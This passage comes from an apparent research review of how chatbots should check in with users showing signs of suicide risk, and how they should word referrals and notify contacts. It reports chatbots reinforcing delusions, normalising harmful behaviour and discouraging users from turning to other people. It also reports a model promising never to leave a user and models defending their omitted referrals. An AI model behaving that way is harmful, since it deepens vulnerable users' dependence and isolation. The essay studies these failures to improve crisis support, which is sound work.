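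Reminders that a chatbot is not human are meant to prevent emotional dependence. In *Ask the expert*, Higley (2026) interviewed Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University who wrote a journal commentary on the subject with Linnea Laestadius. Campos-Castillo sees no clear evidence that the reminders work. In several studies, people grew attached to a chatbot even though they already knew it wasn't human.

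Campos-Castillo also argues that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because they believe that, unlike a person, it won't judge or tease them. The reminder could encourage them to disclose more, and sharing intimate details tends to strengthen attachment. It may also cause sadness, particularly in someone who feels they have no one else. Campos-Castillo fears that, in the worst case, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in an isolated person who wants to join the chatbot in its reality.

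There is better evidence that reminders may be useless than that they are dangerous. The harms are inferences from research on disclosure and loneliness, and Campos-Castillo calls for studies of the reminders themselves. Alert fatigue could weaken both the benefits and the harms if people stop reading the reminders. The argument that users already know what is in the reminders also doesn't apply to everyone. A person with psychosis may believe that the chatbot is conscious or is sending them secret messages. But that person needs a careful response when the belief comes up, rather than a notice every three hours.

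### Keeping people's attention

The easiest remedy for a language model is to word its caring question differently each time. Ancker and colleagues say that changing the presentation could help if habituation were the main problem, but they found no sign in their data that it was. Variation may be worth trying with people who get many correct check-ins, but the horror writer would still get 21 mistaken ones.

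There is a stronger case for remembering a refusal, because repeated alerts were associated with lower acceptance in Ancker and colleagues' data. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a study of warnings about common painkillers, also found that each additional alert made an override more likely. It proposed letting clinicians "snooze" the warning for a year but did not test this. Clinicians do seem to want an option between accepting and refusing. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerns high blood pressure in kidney patients, they chose to be reminded at the next visit 15% of the time.

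A year is far too long to silence a suicide check-in after a user declines it, since someone who is fine one month may be in danger the next. A refusal should silence the check-in only until new evidence appears, much as Lumière withheld a repeated offer until its estimate changed. If a user explains that a dark passage belongs to a novel, the next chapter shouldn't trigger the check-in again, but a message about the user's own hopelessness should.

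Developers can also reserve strong warnings for users who show strong evidence of a crisis. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes primary care practices that removed many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the remaining 24,849, compared with almost none of the drug alerts in Ancker and colleagues' study. The practices differed in other ways too, so the screening may explain only part of the difference in acceptance. A chatbot using this approach would ask a gentle question when the signs are weak, and would keep a card on the screen only when they are serious. The two should look different, so that people who have learned to dismiss one don't automatically dismiss the other.

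The evidence for these remedies is limited even in medicine. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that three of them have each proved feasible only in single-site studies: ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular clinician tends to reject. The machine-learning approach would be risky for check-ins because someone determined to hide a crisis may dismiss every one, and software that learned from those dismissals would stop offering that person help.

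## What the check-in says

A check-in can reach the right person at a good moment and still fail because of its wording. Most research on the tone people want from software concerns trivial matters, such as reminders and shopping. Surveys of people with mental health problems, studies of asking about suicide, and tests of chatbots are more relevant to users in crisis.

### The tone people want from software

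In *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024) studied software that talks to people as though it were a person. They asked 80 adult smartphone users, mostly in Britain, Canada and Ireland, about times when they disliked how an app, a self-checkout machine or another automated system spoke to them. Eleven of the 80 then kept diaries for up to a week, recording 125 irritating notifications between them. They also took part in interviews and small workshops.

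Participants found four habits manipulative. Some apps played on their emotions, for example by claiming to miss them. Others were pushy, giving orders or nagging, which 26% of survey respondents mentioned. A few were passive-aggressive. The fourth habit was "mothering", or showing a parent's concern for an adult. One person felt bad about not being ready for bed when their phone announced that bedtime was near. Only 8% of survey respondents mentioned mothering, but six of the 11 interviewees did.

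Other messages offended people by accident. On the day one participant climbed a mountain for the first time, an app told them they had reached 73% of their step goal. People also disliked software that obviously faked understanding or concern. In the survey, 39% described examples of this, often a greeting that every user would get.

Most people (61%) wanted software to be neutral and to the point, and many (44%) wanted it to stay in its role as a tool or service. They also wanted to be able to answer back. One compared a mothering app to "a parent you can't chat back to". Alberts and colleagues advise designers not to assume that a user needs help. A check-in can't follow this advice completely, but it can ask whether the user needs help.

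The study was small and covered mostly petty annoyances. The researchers asked only about bad experiences, and their percentages count the people who happened to mention a complaint, so they don't measure how many would agree with it. They ran the survey in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The study can still show how a well-meant message goes wrong. Someone who feels worthless may have more reason than a shopper to resent scripted concern that isn't real. The finding about pushiness is harder to apply, because insistence that would be rude at a checkout may be right when someone is about to attempt suicide.

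The workshops came closest to the subject, since all three groups chose to discuss a therapy chatbot. One group wanted users to be able to skip the chatbot's questions, another wanted them to be able to pause the session, and the third wanted the chatbot to listen as well as give advice.

People who have been nearer to a crisis have similar preferences. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. They rated the importance of seven qualities from 1 to 5, putting honesty about uncertainty and limitations first (4.46) and emotional warmth last, though they still considered warmth important (3.99).

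Survey respondents were less tolerant of stock phrases. Of the 81% who had received generic or repetitive replies, 64% said AI should not respond that way. People who got more of these replies also reported worse outcomes, such as stronger urges to harm themselves, although the survey can't show which came first.

### Asking directly about suicide

Many health professionals believe that asking about suicide can make a person more suicidal, according to *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* Three reviews have found no sign that it does. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combined the results of 13 studies and found no significant harm from asking. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly after people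 answered questions about suicide or saw related material. The drop was about an eighth of a standard deviation, and nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. Some of the drop may be ordinary recovery, because the comparison was between the same people at earlier and later times.

It is more informative to compare people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who were not. Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier made this comparison across eight studies in *What's the harm in asking?* and found that asking had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-harm or distress. They call for more high-quality trials before drawing a firm conclusion. Asking could still cause a small average harm, but there is no good evidence that it does.

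In most of this research, a person asked the question or handed over the questionnaire. The best evidence about machines comes from studies of phone apps that ask about suicidal thoughts several times a day. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) used an app to send questions four times a day for three weeks to 82 people with recent suicidal thoughts or attempts. On average, their mood did not get worse. Afterwards, 69% rated the experience as positive, but 22% said it had worsened their mood and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report these effects.

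Kivelä and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that isolated the effect of asking about suicide. For two weeks, one group answered questions on a device, including some about suicide, and another answered questions about other bad experiences. The groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts, attempts or self-harm.

For *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) sent questions three times a day to 83 young outpatients in China. Suicidal thoughts became slightly less severe as the number of surveys increased, though this varied from person to person. Human contact may explain part of the improvement, because a researcher got in touch with anyone who gave a high-risk answer, usually within 15 minutes. Four patients complained of distress, and two of them felt monitored.

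A machine can therefore ask about suicide repeatedly without making most people worse. But these participants had volunteered to answer such questions, and researchers had helped each of them write a safety plan, which lists ways of coping and people to contact. Someone who gets the question from a chatbot while writing a job application hasn't agreed to it and may have no plan. The chatbot's next reply could also do harm, even if the question doesn't. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, a small clinical audit, three patients said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after they talked to a chatbot, and several patients had found its replies dismissive. An audit this small can't establish that the chatbots caused the worsening, but it suggests that developers should test the whole exchange.

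Asking about suicide also has a benefit, because people often don't mention suicidal thoughts unless asked. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes software that estimated how much support people needed from their written answers. Its estimates improved significantly when the researchers added an explicit question about suicide. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimates were measured against therapists' judgements, and the therapists had assessed suicide risk just before judging how much support each person needed.

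### A model that stopped inviting people to talk

A chatbot that never asks may also discourage people from saying more. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested OLMo-2-32b, a language model whose code and training data are public. Forty-three American therapists and trainees played fictional clients, revealing one more risk factor for suicide in each of seven messages, such as hopelessness, past self-harm or an earlier attempt. They worded the disclosures themselves and judged each reply before sending the next message.

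In the 829 replies judged, the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it named a specific source of help in only 41%. It invited the client to keep talking about the problem in just 14%, and did so less often as the conversation went on. When the client's latest disclosure was past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first reply to 0.8% in the seventh.

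Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal and warn that a user could experience it as rejection. However, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the disclosures accumulated. In its first replies, it had an 85% chance of acknowledging past self-harm but only a 27% chance of acknowledging past suicidal thoughts.

Every message added a risk factor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of greater risk from that of a longer conversation. OLMo might give fewer invitations in its seventh reply whatever the topic. A comparison with seven messages about a house move would have helped to show whether this was the case.

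Most current chatbots invite people to keep talking. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first, and 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. After the user declined, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies.

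The chatbots differed much more in whether they kept referring the user to other people. The figures below are shares of the replies from three of the newer models after the user had declined help.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Offered to keep talking | Asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.6% | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% |

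A chatbot can keep talking with a user while still recommending help, as GPT-6 Sol did. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped recommending help after the user refused once, although it raised the subject again in 76% of conversations after the user had moved on to medieval history. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the companies' apps, so features such as Claude's helpline banner did not affect the results.

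### Refusing or continuing to talk

Developers disagree with some clinicians and researchers about how much a chatbot should say to someone in crisis. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some companies design chatbots to protect themselves from lawsuits. These chatbots answer mild questions about sadness but respond to the most serious ones with a refusal and a standard helpline number. This withholds support when the person most needs it, and some people have nobody else to turn to. A teenager describing their distress for the first time may take the standard reply as a rejection and not try again.

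One proposal is for chatbots to behave more like community helpers, who are teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians who learn to spot a crisis and connect people to care. The chatbot would ask directly about risk and keep supporting the user while they looked together for a realistic next step. It would be open about its limits and would recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected.

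The argument rests more on principle than on evidence that refusals cause harm. Many of the people who wrote the article have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and the article suggests that governments might shield companies from liability if they follow approved guidelines. Microsoft could benefit from the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

People's reactions to refusals are more mixed than the argument suggests. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate the effects of refusals in realistic scenarios from extremely harmful (1) to extremely helpful (7). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral 4. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the immediate ones (3.49). The scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, which tend to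 describe bad experiences, so typical refusals might have scored higher.

The case against continuing is that a comforting chatbot may agree with harmful ideas or make the user dependent on it. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites case reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions and concerns that they displace human relationships, but describes the evidence as preliminary. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54% of people, and 67% of those with active suicidal thoughts, recalled AI normalising harmful behaviour, discouraging them from talking to others or reinforcing an unfounded belief. People whose chatbots more often encouraged them to keep talking tended to rely on AI more, though the correlation was modest (0.24).

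The same survey also has some evidence in chatbots' favour. People who used AI more often for emotional support were no more likely to recall these harmful behaviours, which suggests that the amount of conversation matters less than what the chatbot says. Of the 107 people who considered it very important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said that it did so often or almost every time. These are people's own impressions, however, and even for crisis services where humans reply by text, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports good evidence of less distress in the short term but too little evidence to judge the effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

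The two sides are closer than they seem, since both would have the chatbot say something useful while it helps the user reach someone else. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has experienced suicidal thoughts. Whiteside wants chatbots to be "bridges" to other people, not therapists, and to direct users toward human help more firmly as their distress increases. Kaveladze and colleagues also use the word "bridge".

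The two concerns are easier to reconcile because a refusal can hurt someone within minutes, whereas dependence takes weeks or months to develop. In an acute crisis, a chatbot should usually keep talking, but in a way that guards against dependence. In one conversation that Nepal and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 5 responded to the user's first refusal by promising not to leave. No chatbot can guarantee this, and the promise may make other people seem less necessary. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

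An assistant can also keep talking with a user without agreeing with them. A person with psychosis who believes their neighbours are poisoning them needs a reply that takes their fear seriously without treating the poisoning as real.

### Three ways to word a check-in

Suppose that someone who is getting help with a job application writes that their family would be better off without them. This may be a sign of suicidal thoughts or just a bitter remark about money. Here are three possible responses:

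- A scripted warning: "Our system has detected language associated with self-harm. If you are in crisis, please contact a helpline or the emergency services."
- A vague expression of concern: "I'm so worried about you. Things sound really hard at the moment. Please look after yourself tonight."
- A direct question: "You wrote that your family would be better off without you. Some people who say that are thinking about suicide. Are you? If not, just tell me and we'll carry on with your application."

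The scripted warning is predictable, and clinicians can check every word in advance. It contains no feigned emotion, and it directs people to help even if they can't bring themselves to answer a question. But it doesn't show which words triggered it, so a user who was complaining about money can't easily correct the mistake. It is also the kind of generic message that most people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues rejected. Of six replies to a statement of suicidal thoughts, respondents ranked highest the one that acknowledged the user first and then showed crisis resources. Showing the resources immediately ranked lower. Adding a sentence about what the user had written would therefore improve the warning.

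The vague message is warmer and does little harm if the user is fine, but it leaves a person in crisis to bring up suicide themselves. OLMo's replies had a similar fault, since they showed plenty of empathy but often didn't acknowledge the danger. The message also expresses a worry that the software may not feel, and telling an adult to look after themselves tonight comes close to mothering. The most likely answer is "thanks, I will", which gives the chatbot almost no information.

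The direct question uses the word "suicide", which the reviews suggest is safe, and it can produce an informative answer. It repeats the user's own words, so the user can see why the chatbot is asking and explain what they meant. It also makes "no" easy to say by promising that the conversation will continue. A question such as "You're not thinking of suicide, are you?" would make "no" too easy, because it implies that "no" is the right answer.

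This version has drawbacks too. Being asked about suicide by mistake is more startling than being offered sympathy by mistake. Some participants in the study by Alberts and colleagues found it creepy when software knew too much about them, so quoting a remark from last month would be riskier than quoting one from a minute ago. Someone who wants to hide a crisis can also say no, and the chatbot should accept that answer until new signs of danger appear.

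When the evidence is weak, a chatbot could begin with "What makes you say that?" and ask about suicide only if the answer is worrying. This is tentative, like the advice of the Lumière experts, who learned to start with "if". The question would be a poor choice after a clear statement of intent, when the chatbot needs to find out quickly whether the person is safe.

No published trial appears to have compared wordings like these among people in crisis. The closest evidence is the ranking of six replies, which concerned an imagined conversation in which the user had already disclosed suicidal thoughts. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that offered resources or a human to replies that continued the conversation, while those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference on average. A company that tested its wording only on the general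 public could easily choose a message that mainly suits people at low risk.

If the user answers "yes", the chatbot should acknowledge this, ask whether they are in immediate danger and offer help. It should also ask what makes it hard to contact someone. Nepal and colleagues found that only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked about such obstacles. Yet 62% of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry another person. Someone who believes their family would be better off without them is unlikely to call a relative just because a chatbot suggests it.

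## Which offers of help people accept

A user who admits to suicidal thoughts still needs an offer of help they will use. Researchers have judged such offers by four measures that are easy to confuse: whether people like the offer, follow it, reach help, and are safer afterwards. Someone may be grateful for a helpline card and never call. Another person may press the call button, wait ten minutes and hang up, and the company will still count the press as a success. Even a completed call may leave the caller in as much danger as before.

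People can accept an offer of help, by liking or following it, without benefiting from it, even when little is at stake. In one of the Georgia Tech experiments on office software, most people who received unrequested suggestions liked them, although the advice didn't appear to save any time. Chatbot companies have much better data on acceptance than on benefit, because they can count clicks within seconds but may never learn whether the user ended up safer.

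### What people did after turning to a chatbot

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues asked 53 American adults to describe their most memorable experience of turning to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. The team, which included several Microsoft researchers, also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. Among the chatbot users, 79% were satisfied with the conversation, 53% had never tried a helpline, and only three people said they were often or always likely to contact one.

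A third of respondents chose a chatbot because they feared other people would judge them. Almost as many (32%) had no friend or professional available at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. About a quarter (26%) didn't want to burden anyone. In 40% of cases, trouble involving someone close set off the crisis, so the person the respondent would normally have called was sometimes part of the problem. One respondent was having problems with their boyfriend, who was their only support.

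After using the chatbot, 60% of respondents took what the researchers consider a positive step: 22% used a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Satisfaction was about twice as common as turning to another person. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated with these recommendations and went to sleep.

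The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America, so people who had found chatbots useless or harmful may have been less likely to take part. Respondents described events from memory, and the researchers didn't collect transcripts, so they couldn't check what the chatbots had said. Without a comparison group, they also couldn't tell whether some of the people who sought professional care would have done so anyway.

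The helpline finding is weak evidence about the people most likely to need a suicide helpline, because only four of the 53 respondents said that active suicidal thoughts had led them to the chatbot. Zero out of 53 is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which would mean a large number of callers on a service the size of ChatGPT.

### Whether chatbots offer a way to reach help

People can accept a chatbot's offer of help only if it makes one, and Nix's TIME article reported that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the article, is by researchers at the company Scale AI. It tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. A language model drafted a checklist for each conversation, a clinician revised it, and three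 other language models judged whether the replies met it.

With criteria weighted by importance, the median model met 83% of those for recognising the crisis, 70% of those for directing the user to help and 46% of those for calming the situation. In 36,337 cases, a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, but in 12,824 of these (35.3%) it missed at least one criterion for directing the user to help. This rate was 15.9% for the highest-scoring model and 69.6% for the lowest-scoring.

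"Fail to refer" overstates this result, because a reply that missed a criterion could still contain a referral. The researchers examined 200 random failures and found that 94.5% offered some way to reach human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no way to reach human help. If that sample is typical, models recognised the crisis but offered no human help in about 2% of cases (0.055 × 0.353). Most of the other failures were incomplete or generic referrals, such as advice to see a professional when the scenario called for a specific service.

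The scoring also considers only the chatbot's final reply. In 21% of the failures from longer conversations, the chatbot had suggested a way to reach help earlier but didn't repeat it at the end. That omission could matter if the danger had grown, but repeating the referral in every reply may irritate people, as it did the respondent who went to sleep. Longer replies also tended to score higher. The leading model's typical reply was 747 words, which someone in crisis may not read, compared with 320 for the median model. Adjusting for length would move the leading model from first place to seventh.

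When Rein and colleagues showed the models a reply that met a criterion they had missed, the models usually preferred their own. For criteria about directing users to help, they explicitly argued that the omission was right 39% of the time. The study doesn't settle whether they were right, which is a clinical question. It measures what chatbots offer to simulated users, so it can't show whether a real person would accept.

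### A helpline number on its own

Search engines were showing helpline notices long before chatbots did. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) analysed ten months of anonymous suicide-related searches on Google and Bing by people in Hong Kong, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. People who saw a notice were no more or less likely to search for suicide again. Ajmani and colleagues cite this as evidence that such notices don't get people to use helplines, but the study didn't track calls, and someone could call a helpline and still search again the next day.

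A randomised trial of search advertising provides some evidence that presentation affects whether people accept help. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports that many people clicked on an ad offering help even though a hotline banner probably appeared above it. Many then called the national hotline from the page the ad opened. So at least some people who pass over a standard banner are willing to call.

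Social networks also show hotline numbers automatically when young people search for or post about suicide. Ajmani and colleagues say that few people use a hotline presented out of context like this. They cite *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), which reports a randomised test of a short exercise meant to increase use.

Referrals from trained people often fail too. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, describes an American study of 376 callers to the national lifeline. Of the suicidal and other crisis callers who received a referral, 44% later used mental health care. The rest cited their own attitudes to treatment, its cost and practical obstacles. These people had already called a stranger for help, so a card in a chat window would probably not do better.

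### Asking what stands in the way

A chatbot can respond to this reluctance by asking about it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock) reports a 2017 test of this on Koko, an app where people post about their problems and other users reply. Software flagged 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators helping in uncertain cases. All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services.

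A random half also got a question about how likely they were to use the services, and 22% said "very likely". Those who gave a different answer could pick reasons for not using the services from a list and read a short reply to each. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53%), didn't want anyone to call the police (43%) and felt their thoughts were too intense (31%). The reply about the police said that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

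Several hours later, Koko asked people whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group that got the earlier question said yes, compared with 39.8% of the group that saw only the list. But 59% of the people flagged never answered the follow-up. If none of them had tried a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person trying a service for every 23 who got the earlier question.

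An increase that small can still be worthwhile. The hypothetical detector described earlier correctly flags 1,350 people in crisis each week. If they responded like Koko's users, about 59 more of them would try a crisis service. The chatbot would have to ask all 11,335 people it flagged, or about 190 for each extra person who tried a service. That seems reasonable, since the question takes only a few seconds to answer.

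However, this outcome is weaker evidence than it looks. "Trying" a service could mean anything from a long conversation with a counsellor to opening a web page. About 18% of the people Koko flagged said they weren't in crisis, yet 41% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Either many of them had hidden a crisis at first or some of the reported use wasn't real. The trial also didn't measure whether anyone was safer, and one of the researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko.

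A Dutch trial of the same idea had nearly the opposite result. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,222 people who had taken a self-test on the national helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and weren't very likely to contact the helpline. Of these, 772 finished the trial. The researchers asked everyone what was holding them back. One group then read a message tailored to each person's answer, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, while the other group read general advice.

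The tailored message made people slightly more satisfied, and they rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 out of 5, compared with 2.55). But it didn't increase the share who clicked through to the helpline, which was 33.1% with the tailored message and 35.7% with the general advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On Koko, by contrast, the extra questions increased reported use of crisis services but had no detectable effect on satisfaction. About three-quarters of all users said the bot had done a good job. A company that tested only for satisfaction would have chosen the Dutch message over Koko's.

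Perhaps the benefit comes from asking the question rather than from the tailored reply. Koko's comparison group was never asked a question, but both Dutch groups were. About a third of each Dutch group clicked through, while fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test visit the helpline's contact page. The comparison is loose because the Dutch participants had volunteered for research and the last page offered them two buttons, "helpline" and "exit". A trial could test this by comparing people who see only the number, people who are also asked the question, and people who are asked the question and get a tailored reply.

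Software can respond to people's reasons for not seeking help without a language model. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this with simple if-then rules. But a chatbot that uses a language model could address reasons that a fixed message handles badly. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason was that people thought their problems weren't serious enough. Koko's designers left out a similar reason because they couldn't know whether a particular user was wrong about it. A chatbot could ask a few more questions to find out whether the user was wrong.

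Other obstacles are real problems rather than misunderstandings. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% of people had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if they had to go into hospital. Talking about who could stay with the husband might help this person, but reassurance about how rarely helplines call the police wouldn't.

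### Preparing someone to contact another person

Ajmani and colleagues propose that chatbots prepare people for human contact instead of only telling them to seek it. They borrow from a theory of behaviour change in which people contemplate a step, prepare for it and then act. A person who opens a chatbot in a crisis has recognised that they need help but may not be ready to talk to anyone. The chatbot could help them think of someone who might support them, work out what to say and practise saying it. It would also try to calm any intention to do harm. The researchers accept that this may be the wrong approach when someone needs emergency help.

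In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of the 202 respondents, and most of those people approved. But these suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional, contacting a trusted person or delaying action on an urge to self-harm. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. They were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than suggestions to contact a professional were.

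These associations may not be causal. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a friend to a user who has mentioned one, and 40% of respondents had turned to AI partly because they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Most respondents (71%) were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so a professional referral could do less for them. Still, the finding is a reason to test suggestions about friends more carefully, since current chatbots seem to focus mostly on professional referrals.

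The assistant could then help the user write a message to a friend. A user who doesn't want to be a burden may find it easier to send "Are you free to talk tonight?" than to explain everything at once. Varadarajan and colleagues recommend testing this kind of help. They cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them, though those experiments weren't about suicidal crises. A draft also lets the user decide whether to contact the friend, unlike an alert that the company sends.

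The chatbot shouldn't assume that a particular friend or relative is safe. One person in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues was in distress about being LGBTQ+, hadn't told family or friends and lived in a homophobic area. Another wrote to a friend with ChatGPT's help, but the message ended the friendship. The chatbot could first ask whom the user would feel comfortable telling and, if there is nobody, offer a helpline or another service.

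Members of the same team have since designed a larger survey about how chatbots should respond to people in acute crises. Microsoft Research's *Designing appropriate crisis management strategies for AI* describes a plan to recruit about 400 adults who have experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or have known someone who has. The team does not appear to have published the results yet. The results should show more clearly which responses people prefer, but not which ones they would act on.

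### A short exercise

An exercise gives users some help immediately, without their having to call or message anyone. Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022) tested three exercises, each taking five to eight minutes, in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*. Koko offered them to people who searched the social network Tumblr for terms related to suicide or self-harm.

The researchers used star ratings and completion rates to judge whether people accepted the exercises. They also measured hopelessness, self-hatred and the desire to stop self-harming before and after the exercises. According to Ajmani and colleagues, self-hatred fell. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst and often feel a little better soon afterwards. The results can't show how long the improvement lasted.

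Chatbots already offer similar help in conversation, and 22% of people in the crisis survey tried a suggested coping technique. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbots more often helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to report having delayed acting on suicidal or self-harm urges (a correlation of 0.39 among 98 people). Delay can save a life if the urge passes. But people who were already better at coping may have been more likely to ask for this kind of help.

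### Comparing the four offers

The table shows what these studies measured for each kind of offer.

| Offer | Liking it | Following it | Reaching help | Being safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number alone | Ranked below a reply that acknowledged the user first | Fewer than 10% of Dutch self-test users visited the contact page | 40% of Koko users who answered said they had tried a service | Not measured |
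| Number and a question about obstacles | No clear difference on Koko; slightly higher with a tailored reply in the Dutch trial | A tailored reply brought no more clicks in the Dutch trial | 49% of Koko users who answered said they had tried a service | Not measured |
| Help with writing to a friend | Not measured | Not measured | Suggesting a friend went with twice the odds of contacting someone trusted | Not measured |
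| Short exercise | Star ratings on Tumblr | Completion rates on Tumblr | One randomised test on social media | Less self-hatred immediately afterwards |

The last column is nearly empty, and less self-hatred is only an indirect sign of safety. Better evidence about safety comes from services staffed by people. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) evaluated how suicidal callers fared, and Ajmani and colleagues cite it as evidence that the line reduces immediate risk.

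*Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes* (2025) examined a mental health platform's outreach to people after a screening for suicidal thoughts. Those who had this contact had 30% lower odds of reporting such thoughts again. The study was observational, so people who responded to the outreach may already have been more willing or able to recover.

Even if reaching a helpline makes people safer on average, the extra people whom a chatbot persuades to call could benefit less than the average caller. They are by definition more reluctant than those who would have called anyway, and they may hang up sooner or say less.

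None of the uptake experiments took place inside a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Randomised trials of specialised therapy chatbots have found that symptoms improved, but Varadarajan and colleagues note that these trials tend to exclude people at acute risk. The results may not carry over to someone who has been talking to a general chatbot for an hour and would rather keep talking to it than call a stranger.

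For now, combining the offers makes sense. A helpline number takes up little space, and some people will use it. Asking people what keeps them from trying a service has the best experimental support for getting them to try one, and the answer can guide the next offer. Someone who fears burdening others might want help writing a message, while someone who isn't ready to talk to anyone could start with an exercise. The chatbot should offer one or two of these at a time, because a long menu would be hard to take in during a crisis.

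A company could test the combination by randomly varying what users see and asking them a day later whether they had talked to anyone and whether they felt safe. Koko's experience suggests that the follow-up would be the hardest part. People who didn't answer were somewhat more likely to have been at high risk than those who did (51% compared with 46%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant). A trial that counts only those who reply could therefore miss many of the people in the greatest danger.

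## Notifying another person

With a helpline card or a draft message to a friend, the user still has to make contact. A company can instead tell someone else that the user may be in danger. This can help people who would never ask for help, but a mistake is hard to undo once the message has frightened a relative.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's Trusted Contact is for adults with personal ChatGPT accounts. It works in five steps:

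1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives that person's email address, and preferably a phone number too.
2. The person receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose someone else.
3. If automated monitoring later suggests that the user is in serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests opening words.
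4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short notice, which gives the general reason but nothing from the chat.

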